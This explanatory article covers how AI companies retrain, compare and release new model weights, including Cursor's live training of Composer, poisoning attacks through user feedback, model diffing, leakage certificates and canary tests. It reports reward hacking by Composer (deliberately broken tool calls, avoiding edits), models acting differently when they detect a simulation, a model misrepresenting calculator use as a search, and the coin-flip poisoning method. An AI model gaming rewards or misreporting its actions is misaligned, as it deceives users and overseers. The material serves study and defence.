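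Moving the weights takes little of the five hours. Cursor and Fireworks send only the differences between one checkpoint and the next, which can be a twentieth of the size of the full model, and rebuild an exact copy at the other end. The serving system pauses for about 30 seconds to load it. The time users take to react is a firmer limit on how short the cycle can be. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer and clearer, since users would judge finished work. Cassano expects the cycle to become longer again for this reason.

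Cursor accepts these drawbacks because a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. Cassano also said that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently in it. But live training exposes customers to the model's bad attempts, which would only waste computing time in a simulation.

### What Cursor's results leave out

Cursor tested real-time training on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent.

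Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes, test lengths or margins of error. If 80 percent of edits stayed in the code before, and the 2.28 percent is a relative increase, 81.8 percent would stay now. With 1,000 edits in each group, chance alone would often produce a difference of that size, but with 100,000 it almost never would. Cursor has enough traffic for the larger test, so chance is probably not the main worry. A bigger problem is that both user measures may closely resemble the rewards that Composer trained on. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed that it is wrong.

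Jackson and colleagues don't say how often the evaluation suite has stopped a checkpoint, whether Cursor has ever withdrawn one after release, or how long it keeps old ones. The cycle they describe includes a test before release but no rollback procedure.

Meta has published more about a comparable system, a chat model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven-day A/B tests, typically with 10 percent of traffic in each group, and gives confidence intervals. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use of the product. Composer could go through 33 five-hour cycles in a week, so Cursor cannot test every checkpoint for that long and keep to its schedule. Testing a single checkpoint would also miss the combined effect of dozens of small updates.

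### Two ways around a bad score

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Cursor has described two cases in Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by issuing a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. As an invented example, suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at one in five difficult tasks. A real attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. Discarded examples don't change the weights, so broken calls make up a growing share of the model's behaviour. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do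 not explain how the company noticed the problem.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Tab's formula deliberately gives a score of 0 for showing nothing, because silence is often the right choice for a tool that interrupts people. Clarifying questions are sometimes right for Composer too, when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed the decline because they monitored how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

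### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since a model can exploit any flaw in the software that collects and scores users' reactions. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. Each attempted cheat "essentially becomes a bug report" because real users want their work done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

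This argument is convincing for some kinds of cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which an AI agent deleted a feature from a program and the model had to rebuild it. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it reconstructed a third-party API by decompiling Java code. A customer who wants a new feature has no deleted original for the model to find, so live training prevents tricks like the first one.

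The two cases from live training give the argument less support. Broken tool calls probably annoyed users, but Cursor's software discarded the examples that contained them. In the other case, Cursor credits its monitoring of the edit rate, not complaints, with catching the problem. A user's annoyance can lead to a correction only if it affects the reward or a measurement that an engineer looks at. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but the reward did not do so in either of their cases.

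Meta's experience suggests that real users help when a model's training score stops matching what people like. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then trained the chat model to score higher on it. The reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. In the A/B test, the share of days on which people used the product barely changed, and active users used it 2.9 percent less. The chat model had learned to raise its score in ways that people did not like. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the reward model rated version 12 higher in only 43.7 percent of comparisons. Meta now treats such a gap as a warning and tries to keep the reward model's preference rate for a new version below 65 percent.

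Meta could detect the fault here from real users because it compared the reward model's score with a separate measurement of what they did. Even that comparison would miss a fault that people enjoy, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o's sycophantic update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Cursor's claim therefore seems right for cheating that harms users in ways they soon notice, but much weaker for flattery or code with a hidden security flaw.

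### Why a click is easier to learn from than a conversation

Recommendation and advertising systems were learning from users' live behaviour before Cursor applied the idea to language models. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system of that name built by ByteDance, TikTok's owner. One stream of data records what users do, such as clicking or liking. A second records what the model knew about the user and the item when it made the recommendation. The system matches records from the two streams by an identification number to make training examples. Some actions come late, such as a purchase made days after the user saw the product, so the system keeps older records on disk until they are needed.

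Most recommendations get no click, and the system trains on only a sample of these. This makes the click rate look higher than it is, but multiplying the apparent odds of a click by the fraction of non-clicks kept corrects the error. For example, if 1 percent of recommendations get a click, and the system keeps every click but only a tenth of the non-clicks, then 1,000 recommendations leave 10 clicks and 99 non-clicks. The apparent odds are 10 to 99, or about 0.101. Multiplying by one tenth gives odds of about 0.0101, which correspond to the true click rate of 1 percent.

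Unlike Composer, Monolith changes its weights while it serves users. The model has a row of numbers for each user and each item, and a smaller network that all of them share. ByteDance's servers send the changed rows to the live system every few minutes and update the shared network less often. The live model therefore mixes newer and older weights, and may not match any saved checkpoint. ByteDance saves the training servers' weights once a day, so a server that fails can lose a day of learning, which the company found tolerable. A daily copy would not be enough for an operator who needed to restore the exact model that was running at a given time.

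The recommender's task is easier to check because it predicts an event that soon either happens or does not. If the model gives each of 10,000 recommendations a 3 percent chance of a click, about 300 should get one. Counting the clicks tests the model's predictions, but not whether the videos were worth watching. Tab's signal, whether the user accepts or rejects a suggestion, is almost as direct.

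Conversations have no such event. Meta tried several substitutes, including heart and thumb reactions, written feedback, and whether the user continued within ten minutes. A user who continues may be enjoying the conversation or correcting a mistake. Meta kept two of these signals, continuing and thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

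Long sessions add to the difficulty. A Composer session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one wrong tool call among hundreds has little effect on the final score. In simulated training, Cursor inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, then trains the model to respond without the hint as it would have with it. Writing the hint requires knowing where the mistake was, and nobody can tell that just from a user seeming unhappy at the end of a session.

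### How users can poison the signal

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. When a company trains on feedback, an attacker may need only an ordinary account. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could write prompts and vote on the answers but not write the answers.

The user asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a true or false statement depending on the result. If the false statement appears, the user gives it a thumbs-up. The coin flip matters because training can only reinforce a false answer that the model sometimes produces, and has little to reinforce if the model always produces it. In one version of the attack, the user adds an ordinary question on the subject, so that training links the false answer to the question itself.

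One of the false statements was that an invented animal, the wag, exists. Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5 percent of two-option tests. Afterwards it did so in 51 percent, or 65 percent when the attack included the ordinary question. In another test, the attack made the model write programs that skip the check on a website's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept data. This flaw appeared in 60 percent of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that relied on such a test before release would not have noticed the attack.

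Honest feedback did not dilute the attack much. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34 percent of the time without poisoning and 73 percent with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, perhaps because they all push the weights the same way while the honest examples push in many unrelated directions.

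The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words. In most of those tests it reverted to its earlier answers. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16 percent of the time. A second training method also had smaller effects, with false choices in 11 percent of two-option tests and 5 percent of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues used small models and did not attack a commercial service, whose defences they could not examine. They found that GPT-5 follows the coin-flip instruction, giving the false statement in 43 percent of trials, so using a stronger model does not prevent the first step of the attack.

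It is unclear whether this attack would work on Cursor. One hundred poisoned votes in a day of Tab requests would be one in four million, a far smaller share than in the experiment. But the insecure code is a worrying example for a coding tool, because programmers may accept code that works without noticing the missing check. An evaluation suite could catch the change if it tested for that specific flaw, and limiting how much any one account contributes would force an attacker to use many accounts. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations. A model that learns from a few hundred people would have far less honest feedback to offset a malicious employee's.

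## Comparing the new weights with the old before release

Before replacing the old model with a new one, the operator needs to know how their behaviour differs. Operators can learn almost nothing about this from a list of changed weights, so they compare the two models' answers. Researchers are also developing ways to compare what happens inside the models.

### Why a list of changed weights explains so little

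Every weight in a network's file can change without changing the network's answer to any input. One example is a network with two units between its input and its output. The first unit multiplies the input by 2 and the second by 7, and the network then adds 3 times the first result to 5 times the second. For an input of 1, it returns 6 + 35 = 41. If the two units are swapped, the file contains 7, 2, 5 and 3 instead of 2, 7, 3 and 5, but the network still adds the same two products.

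Further training can change a model's behaviour through very small adjustments to its weights. If a model gives option A a score of 0.501 and B 0.500, lowering A's score by 0.002 reverses its choice. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) write in *Delta-Crosscoder* that training on a narrow subject often makes only small, localised changes to a model's internal activity, even when its behaviour changes a great deal. A reviewer therefore cannot identify the important changes by their size.

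### Test suites and regressions

The usual substitute is a test suite, a fixed set of tasks that the operator gives to both models. Suppose the incumbent solves 70 of 100 tasks and the candidate solves 75. The candidate may solve five new tasks and lose none, or it may solve 15 new ones and fail ten that the incumbent solved. The score is the same in both cases, but the second candidate would fail users who relied on those ten kinds of request.

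Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted such regressions in successive releases of open models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They divided the number of regressions by the number of tasks the old version got right, which gives 10/70, or 14 percent, for the second case above. In the five pairs they focused on, the newer model's average accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points higher. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older models solved between 43 and 125, and the newer ones failed 10 to 17 of those. In one regression, on a question about the loudest animal on Earth, the older model chose the blue whale, the answer marked correct in the test, and the newer one chose the howler monkey.

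Knowing which answers are likely to regress would help. On multiple-choice questions, the best warning was low confidence in the new model's answer. On programming problems, a more often useful warning was how much lower a probability the old model assigned to that answer than the new model did. No measure was best everywhere. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. In one of the three cases they describe in detail, this caught 29 percent of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two it gave no clear gain, because the old model also gave wrong answers where the new one would have been right. All of these models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

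Counting regressions requires tasks with known answers, and it misses faults that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Searching for unknown faults is also difficult. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) describes an exercise in which teams of auditors looked for 52 hidden biases that shaped a model's training, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

### Looking for changes inside the models

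Model diffing is the search for differences in how two models process the same text. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long row of numbers called activations. Researchers try to break these down into features, which are patterns that each tend to appear with a recognisable kind of text. They then look for features that the candidate uses but the incumbent does not.

Kassem and colleagues do this with a crosscoder, an additional network that learns one list of features for both models and the strength of each feature in each model. If a feature has strength 1 in the incumbent and 9 in the candidate, the incumbent's share is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, whereas a feature that both models use equally has a share of 0.5. An ordinary crosscoder tends to overlook what a narrow update changed, because it can use only a few features at a time and reduces its error most by representing common patterns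 that both models share. The modified version also penalizes errors in reproducing the difference between the two models' activations, and it reserves 80 percent of the list for features that the models do not share.

The team tried the method on ten models deliberately trained to have a known oddity, such as treating a false claim about baking as true or hinting at a secret word. To check whether a feature caused the oddity, they added it to the model's activations or subtracted it, and watched whether the behaviour appeared or disappeared. The method found features that caused the oddity in every setting they tested. One was active on apologies and refusals containing words like "sorry" and "cannot".

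These were favourable conditions. The models had 1 to 9 billion weights, each had learned one narrow thing, and the researchers knew what they should find. The crosscoder examined a single layer, and it only equalled an existing method that needs no crosscoder. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o combined many adjustments, so their effects would probably be harder to separate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even in a simple case, it is hard to be sure that a feature in the newer model comes from the fine-tuning.

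Kocher and colleagues use only the scores that the old and new models give to possible next words. At thousands of places in ordinary web text, their program subtracts the old model's score for every word from the new model's, notes the largest increases, and counts which words come up most often. A model trained on cake recipes, for instance, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, the program found words related to about a third of the biases in one pass over the text, without being told what to look for. An auditor could use the list as a lead but would still have to work out what the new model does differently.

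Comparing the two models' answers may work about as well as some of these techniques. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences between two models' outputs and found this approach comparable to a method based on internal features.

### Declaring in advance what an update may change

A useful update has to change some answers, so the operator cannot require the old and new models to agree on every answer. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that developers state before training which inputs an update should affect, called the declared scope. For example, a shop that retrains its assistant on new refund rules could declare all questions about refunds. The developer also publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text of the declaration, so anyone can later check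 that the text has not changed. Without the hash, a developer could redraw the scope around whatever had changed and always report a perfect result. Regulators in the European Union and the United States have begun to accept changes that developers declare beforehand.

After training, the operator gives the same queries to the old and new models and records each case where their decisions differ. Leakage is the share of queries outside the declared scope that get different decisions. Measuring leakage doesn't require knowing which decision was right, so the operator can do it on shadow traffic.

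If m is the share of traffic inside the scope, c the share of decisions that change there, and λ the leakage, the share of all decisions that change is

φ = m·c + (1 − m)·λ.

Usama and Qadir trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on medical exam questions. The update changed 22.1 percent of the decisions on medical questions, which made up 18.4 percent of the traffic, and 9.9 percent of all other decisions. Changes on medical questions therefore affected 0.184 × 0.221 = 4.1 percent of all decisions, and changes elsewhere affected 0.816 × 0.099 = 8.1 percent. In total, about 12 percent of decisions changed, and only a third of those changes were on medical questions. A limit on total change would not have revealed this split. A 2 percent limit would have rejected the update even if nothing outside medical questions had changed, because the intended changes alone exceeded it.

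### How far narrow updates spread

The study's traffic consisted of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains, including medicine, law, general science, news topics and film reviews. A model's decision was the option letter it gave the highest probability. Usama and Qadir kept 30 percent of the queries for use during training and audited the updates on the rest. They left half of these remaining queries untouched until the end to check their conclusions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

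The updates resembled requests a business might make. One taught a model medicine from 2,000 questions and another taught it law. A third, the policy update, taught it to file science and technology news under business. When Usama and Qadir trained such updates as LoRA adapters, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions were inside the declared scope.

Accuracy figures often didn't reveal this leakage. The Qwen medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points but changed 99 out of 1,000 non-medical decisions: about 44 from wrong to right, 33 from right to wrong, and 22 from one wrong answer to another. Counting regressions would have found only the 33 that went from right to wrong, and only if the operator knew the right answers. Leakage counts the 44 improvements against the update as much as the 33 losses.

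The policy update shows why a developer may fail to predict where an update acts. In the training articles, business was always option C and science and technology was always option D, so the model partly learned to prefer C. Outside the news task, 82 to 84 percent of its changed decisions moved to C, and none moved to D. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, leakage in the Qwen model fell from 21.8 to 7.9 percent, so the preference for C caused much of the leakage but not all of it.

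A language model that judged how closely each query matched the description of the update did little better than chance at forecasting which queries the update would affect. For the medical and legal updates, a much better predictor was whether the old model had rated two options almost equally. A short pilot run of the same training also usually predicted the affected queries well. But forecasting the effects does not reduce them. To bring leakage down to 5 percent by widening the declared scope, a developer would have had to declare 19 to 40 percent of all traffic.

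### Anchoring the candidate to the incumbent

Usama and Qadir's remedy is to train the candidate on its task while also penalising it for moving away from the incumbent on other queries. The training program minimises

task error + β × (average divergence from the incumbent),

where β sets how much the second part counts. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. Suppose the incumbent gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3. If the candidate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is

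0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.02.

If the candidate gives options A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.18 and the decision changes from A to B. Usama and Qadir prove that a decision can change only if the divergence is at least half the square of the gap between the incumbent's two leading options. The gap here is 0.4, so the model is guaranteed to still choose A if the divergence stays below 0.08. Across 256 versions that they trained in different ways, leakage had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the average divergence on out-of-scope queries.

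The table gives leakage for the LoRA updates with and without anchoring, at β = 1. The intended effect is the gain in accuracy for medicine and law. For the policy update, it is the increase in the share of science and technology articles that the model files under business.

| Model and update | Leakage without anchoring | Leakage with anchoring | Intended effect, without → with (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
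| Qwen 7B, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Qwen 7B, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 → 6.9 |
| Qwen 7B, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 → 84.3 |
| Llama 8B, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 → 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 → 11.7 |
| Llama 8B, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 → 83.9 |

Other common precautions did worse. Shrinking all the adapter's changes to a quarter of their size left 4.4 to 7.5 percent leakage and roughly halved the effect of the policy update. Adding 1,000 old queries with the incumbent's own answers to the training data, a version of the usual remedy for catastrophic forgetting, also left too much leakage to meet a 5 percent limit.

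Anchoring has drawbacks. On a test of 6,277 medical questions, Qwen gained 2.8 points without anchoring and only 1.5 to 2.2 with it, although the gain looks unchanged in the table, which uses a smaller test. Anchoring also suppresses accidental improvements outside the scope. Training takes longer because the program has to run extra queries at every step. When Usama and Qadir trained all the weights, an update took less than 3 minutes without anchoring and 21 to 23 minutes with the version that worked. No anchored version of the Mistral model reliably met a 5 percent limit.

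The extra queries must also have the same format as the traffic the operator wants to protect. Training the smallest Qwen model on mathematics by reinforcement learning changed the substance of 36 percent of its short factual answers. Anchoring it on multiple-choice queries reduced that only to 29 percent. Adding questions that call for a written answer reduced it to 12 percent, compared with about 6 percent when an unchanged model answered the factual questions again.

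### Working out a certificate by hand

Seeing no changes in a handful of queries doesn't show that leakage is low. Usama and Qadir turn the observations into a certificate, a claim that leakage is below a chosen limit ε, with at most an α chance of error. For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05.

Suppose the operator has checked t out-of-scope queries and seen no changed decision. If leakage were exactly ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)^t. The method compares that figure with the average chance over all possible leakage rates from 0 to 1, which is 1/(t + 1). It issues the certificate once the average is at least 1/α, or 20, times as large. Taking logarithms gives the condition

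t × (−ln(1 − ε)) ≥ ln((t + 1)/α).

For a 5 percent limit, −ln(0.95) is 0.0513. With 157 queries, the left side is 8.053 and the right side is 8.058, so the condition just fails. With 158, the two sides are 8.104 and 8.065, so 158 queries are enough. For a 0.1 percent limit, −ln(0.999) is 0.0010005, and the condition first holds at about 12,400 queries.

An operator who fixed the number of queries in advance could use a simpler rule and stop after 59, since 0.95^59 is just below 0.05. But operators usually watch results come in and stop when they look good, which makes a misleading result more likely. In a simulation with a 2 percent limit, Usama and Qadir recalculated a standard statistical bound after every five queries. This procedure wrongly approved a third of the updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, although the bound's nominal error rate was 5 percent. Their certificate remains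 valid however often the operator checks the results.

Real candidate updates change some decisions, so testing them takes more queries. None of the LoRA updates without anchoring met even the 5 percent limit. The medical, legal and policy updates with anchoring all met it after 200 to 1,750 queries, under a stricter standard that accounted for choosing the best of four candidates. When Usama and Qadir retrained these updates and tested them on held-back queries, all six met the limit again.

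A busy service collects that many queries in moments, but a 5 percent limit is loose. On a service with 400 million requests a day, such as Cursor's Tab, it would permit up to 20 million changed decisions a day. An average can also hide heavy damage to one group of queries. One anchored update, which planted false facts about particular people and places, leaked only 5 to 7 percent overall but changed about 90 percent of the answers to similar questions about other subjects. Usama and Qadir therefore recommend a separate certificate for any group that matters.

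The method suits narrow updates to a model that developers replace at intervals. Cursor trains Composer to be better at coding in general, so it would have to declare nearly all its traffic in scope, which would make low leakage meaningless. The calculation also assumes that the candidate stays fixed while the queries come in, but a model that updates while it serves might have different weights by the 158th query. For models replaced at intervals, developers can add up the limits on successive updates to bound the total change.

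### When an unchanged model disagrees with itself

The 0.1 percent limit is hard to apply for a different reason, which is that an unchanged model doesn't always make the same decisions. Computers round at each step of a long calculation, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which chips add numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but a user's request lands in a different batch each time. The answer can therefore vary even if the operator has turned off random word choice.

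Most of these differences are too small to matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later word in a long reply then depends on that change. Usama and Qadir measured the effect by running the same model twice with different batch sizes. Across their six models, 0.4 to 1.2 percent of multiple-choice decisions changed, so 12,400 queries would not be enough in practice to certify a 0.1 percent limit. For the main Qwen and Llama models, 4 to 7 percent of final answers to mathematics problems changed. In open-ended chat, another language model judged that the reply had changed in substance for 21 percent of prompts with Qwen and 11 percent with Llama, but nobody checked its judgements against people's.

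An operator comparing chat replies from the two models will therefore find many differences that the update did not cause. Counting regressions from one answer per model will also pick up some of this noise. A sensible first step is to compare the incumbent with itself, which gives a baseline for judging the candidate. Without anchoring, the Qwen medical update changed the substance of 42 percent of chat replies, about twice the baseline. With the strongest anchoring, it changed 24 percent, close to the baseline, but no version could get a certificate even for a 10 percent limit.

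Servers can avoid the problem by using calculations whose result doesn't depend on the batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), these are considerably slower, which may be why operators use them mainly for debugging and verification. Comparing two models before release is a kind of verification, so the lower speed may be acceptable.

But removing the noise would not solve the whole problem. Usama and Qadir also kept the batches identical and gave the models an adapter with tiny random weights, which should have had no meaningful effect. The adapter changed the substance of 23 percent of Qwen's chat replies and 28 percent of Llama's. Long replies magnify any small disturbance, whether from rounding or from the weights. For open-ended chat, comparing how often each model flatters people or gives unsafe advice may be more useful than checking whether each pair of replies matches.

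### Conversations and agents

Shadow traffic works best when each request is independent of earlier replies. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that a kettle has broken. The incumbent asks for the order number, and the customer sends it. The candidate would have offered a refund immediately, but its copy of the second request contains the incumbent's question and the customer's answer. The operator learns how the candidate continues the incumbent's conversation, but not how the customer would have responded to the refund offer.

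With an agent, a single different choice can affect everything that follows. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured this with one Qwen model on 80 simulated tasks in which an agent uses software tools over several turns. Every run used the same weights, instructions and settings, and differed only in whether the server reused stored calculations from earlier in the conversation or redid them, which affects rounding. The agent took a different course in 37.4 percent of the tasks with weights stored at 16 bits each, and in 82.5 percent with weights compressed to about 4 bits. A changed word could alter a command to a tool and therefore what the agent saw next, causing the two runs to diverge further. A different course isn't necessarily worse. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable effect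 on overall accuracy.

A candidate with different weights will usually diverge sooner. If it has an independent 5 percent chance of choosing differently from the incumbent at each step, the chance that it has made all the same choices is 60 percent after 10 steps (0.95^10) and 0.6 percent after 100. Nearly all the shadow requests from a long coding session would then contain files and error messages that the candidate's own earlier actions would not have produced.

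Agents also act on the world. If the incumbent issues a refund and the candidate handles a copy of the request, the customer could receive the money twice. The operator has to block the candidate's actions or send them to a simulated shop that returns believable results. Simulated customers, such as those in the banking tasks where Tablan and colleagues tested stored notes, let the candidate handle a request in its own way from start to finish. But another language model generates their reactions, so to learn how real customers react, the operator has to let some of them use the candidate.

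## Trying the new weights on a few users first

A canary release gives the new weights to a small share of users. As long as both versions' weights stay fixed during the test, a model needs the same routing as Google's price service. Measurement is harder for a model, because a bad answer produces no error code. The operator has to decide what counts as a bad answer, find a way to count bad answers, and wait until there are enough to compare the two versions.

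### Setting up the test

If the shop has a new version of its support assistant, it could give that version to 5 percent of its customers and keep another 5 percent on the current version as a fixed comparison group. arc42 recommends using a comparison group of equal size, or comparing rates, because raw totals from a small group and a large one aren't directly comparable.

The shop should assign each customer, rather than each request, to one version. Google points out that the candidate's reply can change what the user sends next, and that the incumbent may receive that next request. In a conversation this could happen at every turn. If the candidate wrongly promises a refund and the incumbent handles the next message, the customer's anger counts against the incumbent.

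The two groups also share servers and databases, so a faulty candidate can make the incumbent worse too, which shrinks the difference between them. Google therefore advises teams to set absolute limits as well. The shop might require complaints to stay below 2 percent in both groups.

The shop can measure the quality of the answers, as well as errors and response times, by recording customers' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, or by having people or another model grade a random sample of conversations.

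The test also needs a stopping rule, written before it begins. Spinnaker, a release tool, turns the comparison into a score, and its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass threshold of 95 and a marginal threshold of 75. For a model, the rule might be to stop at once if the candidate crashes often or gives dangerous advice, and otherwise to wait for a set number of conversations. As with tests for leakage, an operator who stops as soon as the results look good will approve too many bad versions.

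### What error rates and latency miss

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes the canary phase as a few hours to a day spent looking for acute failures. It can catch a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay. Subtler comparisons have to wait until 10 or 50 percent of users have the new version.

Health metrics such as crash rate don't show that a model has begun to flatter people, and some faults even improve these metrics. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Shorter answers take less time to produce, so a canary that measured only latency would have shown an improvement. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction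 four days after adding it. This change was to the model's instructions, but a change to its weights could also reduce quality without worsening the health metrics.

User complaints reveal problems more slowly than a good metric does. In both August 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports of worse answers from normal variation in user feedback, and a canary group produces only a small fraction of those reports.

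### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose 1 percent of conversations with the incumbent contain a bad answer, and the candidate would raise this to 1.2 percent. In 1,000 conversations with each version, the operator would expect about 10 bad ones from the incumbent and 12 from the candidate, a difference that chance alone often produces. Statisticians commonly ask for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the versions do not differ. In a two-sided test, that 5 percent covers apparent improvements as well as apparent harm.

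If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of bad conversations with the incumbent and the candidate, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The square brackets contain the expected chance variation, here 0.0099 + 0.0119 = 0.0218. The squared difference is 0.002² = 0.000004, so n is about 43,000.

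For a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the expression in brackets is about 0.00003 and the squared difference is 0.0000000001, so n is about 2.4 million. Although the rate doubles, with 100,000 conversations in each group the operator would be comparing, on average, one bad conversation with two.

The operator of a large service can't ignore faults this rare. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, an extra 1 bad conversation in every 100,000 would add 5,000 a week.

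Real changes can be as rare as this or somewhat more common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across OpenAI's GPT-5 releases. Replies that the paper's grader flagged for emotional reliance (an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. The table applies the formula to this and other changes, for a service that has a million conversations a day and sends 5 percent of them to the candidate.

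| Change in the rate of bad answers | Needed in each group | Time at 50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 20% (a broken release) | A few dozen | About a minute |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | About an hour |
| 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 | About 20 hours |
| 12.6 to 32.1 in 100,000 | 92,000 | About 2 days |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | About 47 days |

Real tests need more conversations than the formula gives, because it treats conversations as independent and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each customer has ten conversations with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The test for a rise from 1 to 1.2 percent then needs just over 80,000 conversations in each group.

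The formula also assumes that the operator recognises every bad answer. Nobody can read 2.4 million conversations, so another model has to grade them, and it will make mistakes. Suppose it catches every real case but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags about 101 with the incumbent and 102 with the candidate. Detecting that difference would take about 160 million conversations in each group. The operator can avoid needing so many by having people check the flagged conversations, about 2,400 in each group of 2.4 million.

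### Replaying old conversations first

OpenAI has begun to estimate such rates before any user tries the candidate. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the candidate write a new one and grades the result. This resembles shadow traffic but uses stored conversations instead of live ones. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

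Some forecasts were much worse. For emotional reliance with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 per 100,000, a slight fall from the previous version, but measured 32.1 after release. They also underestimated, by a factor of 21, how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which they expect engineers can reduce.

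A canary release could have corrected the forecast for emotional reliance. With 92,000 independent replies in each group, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, if the rise had appeared within the first days and someone had measured it.

### When the next version arrives before the feedback

Google strongly advises teams to run only one canary at a time, because overlapping tests contaminate each other's results. A team that releases daily therefore cannot give each canary a week, and Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves much less time. At 50,000 canary conversations a day, a version would collect about 10,400 in five hours. That is enough to detect a rise from 1 percent to a little over 1.4 percent, but the operator would usually miss a rise to 1.2 percent. If the operator split all its traffic equally between the old and new versions, each group would have about 104,000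 conversations, but half of all users would be testing every new version.

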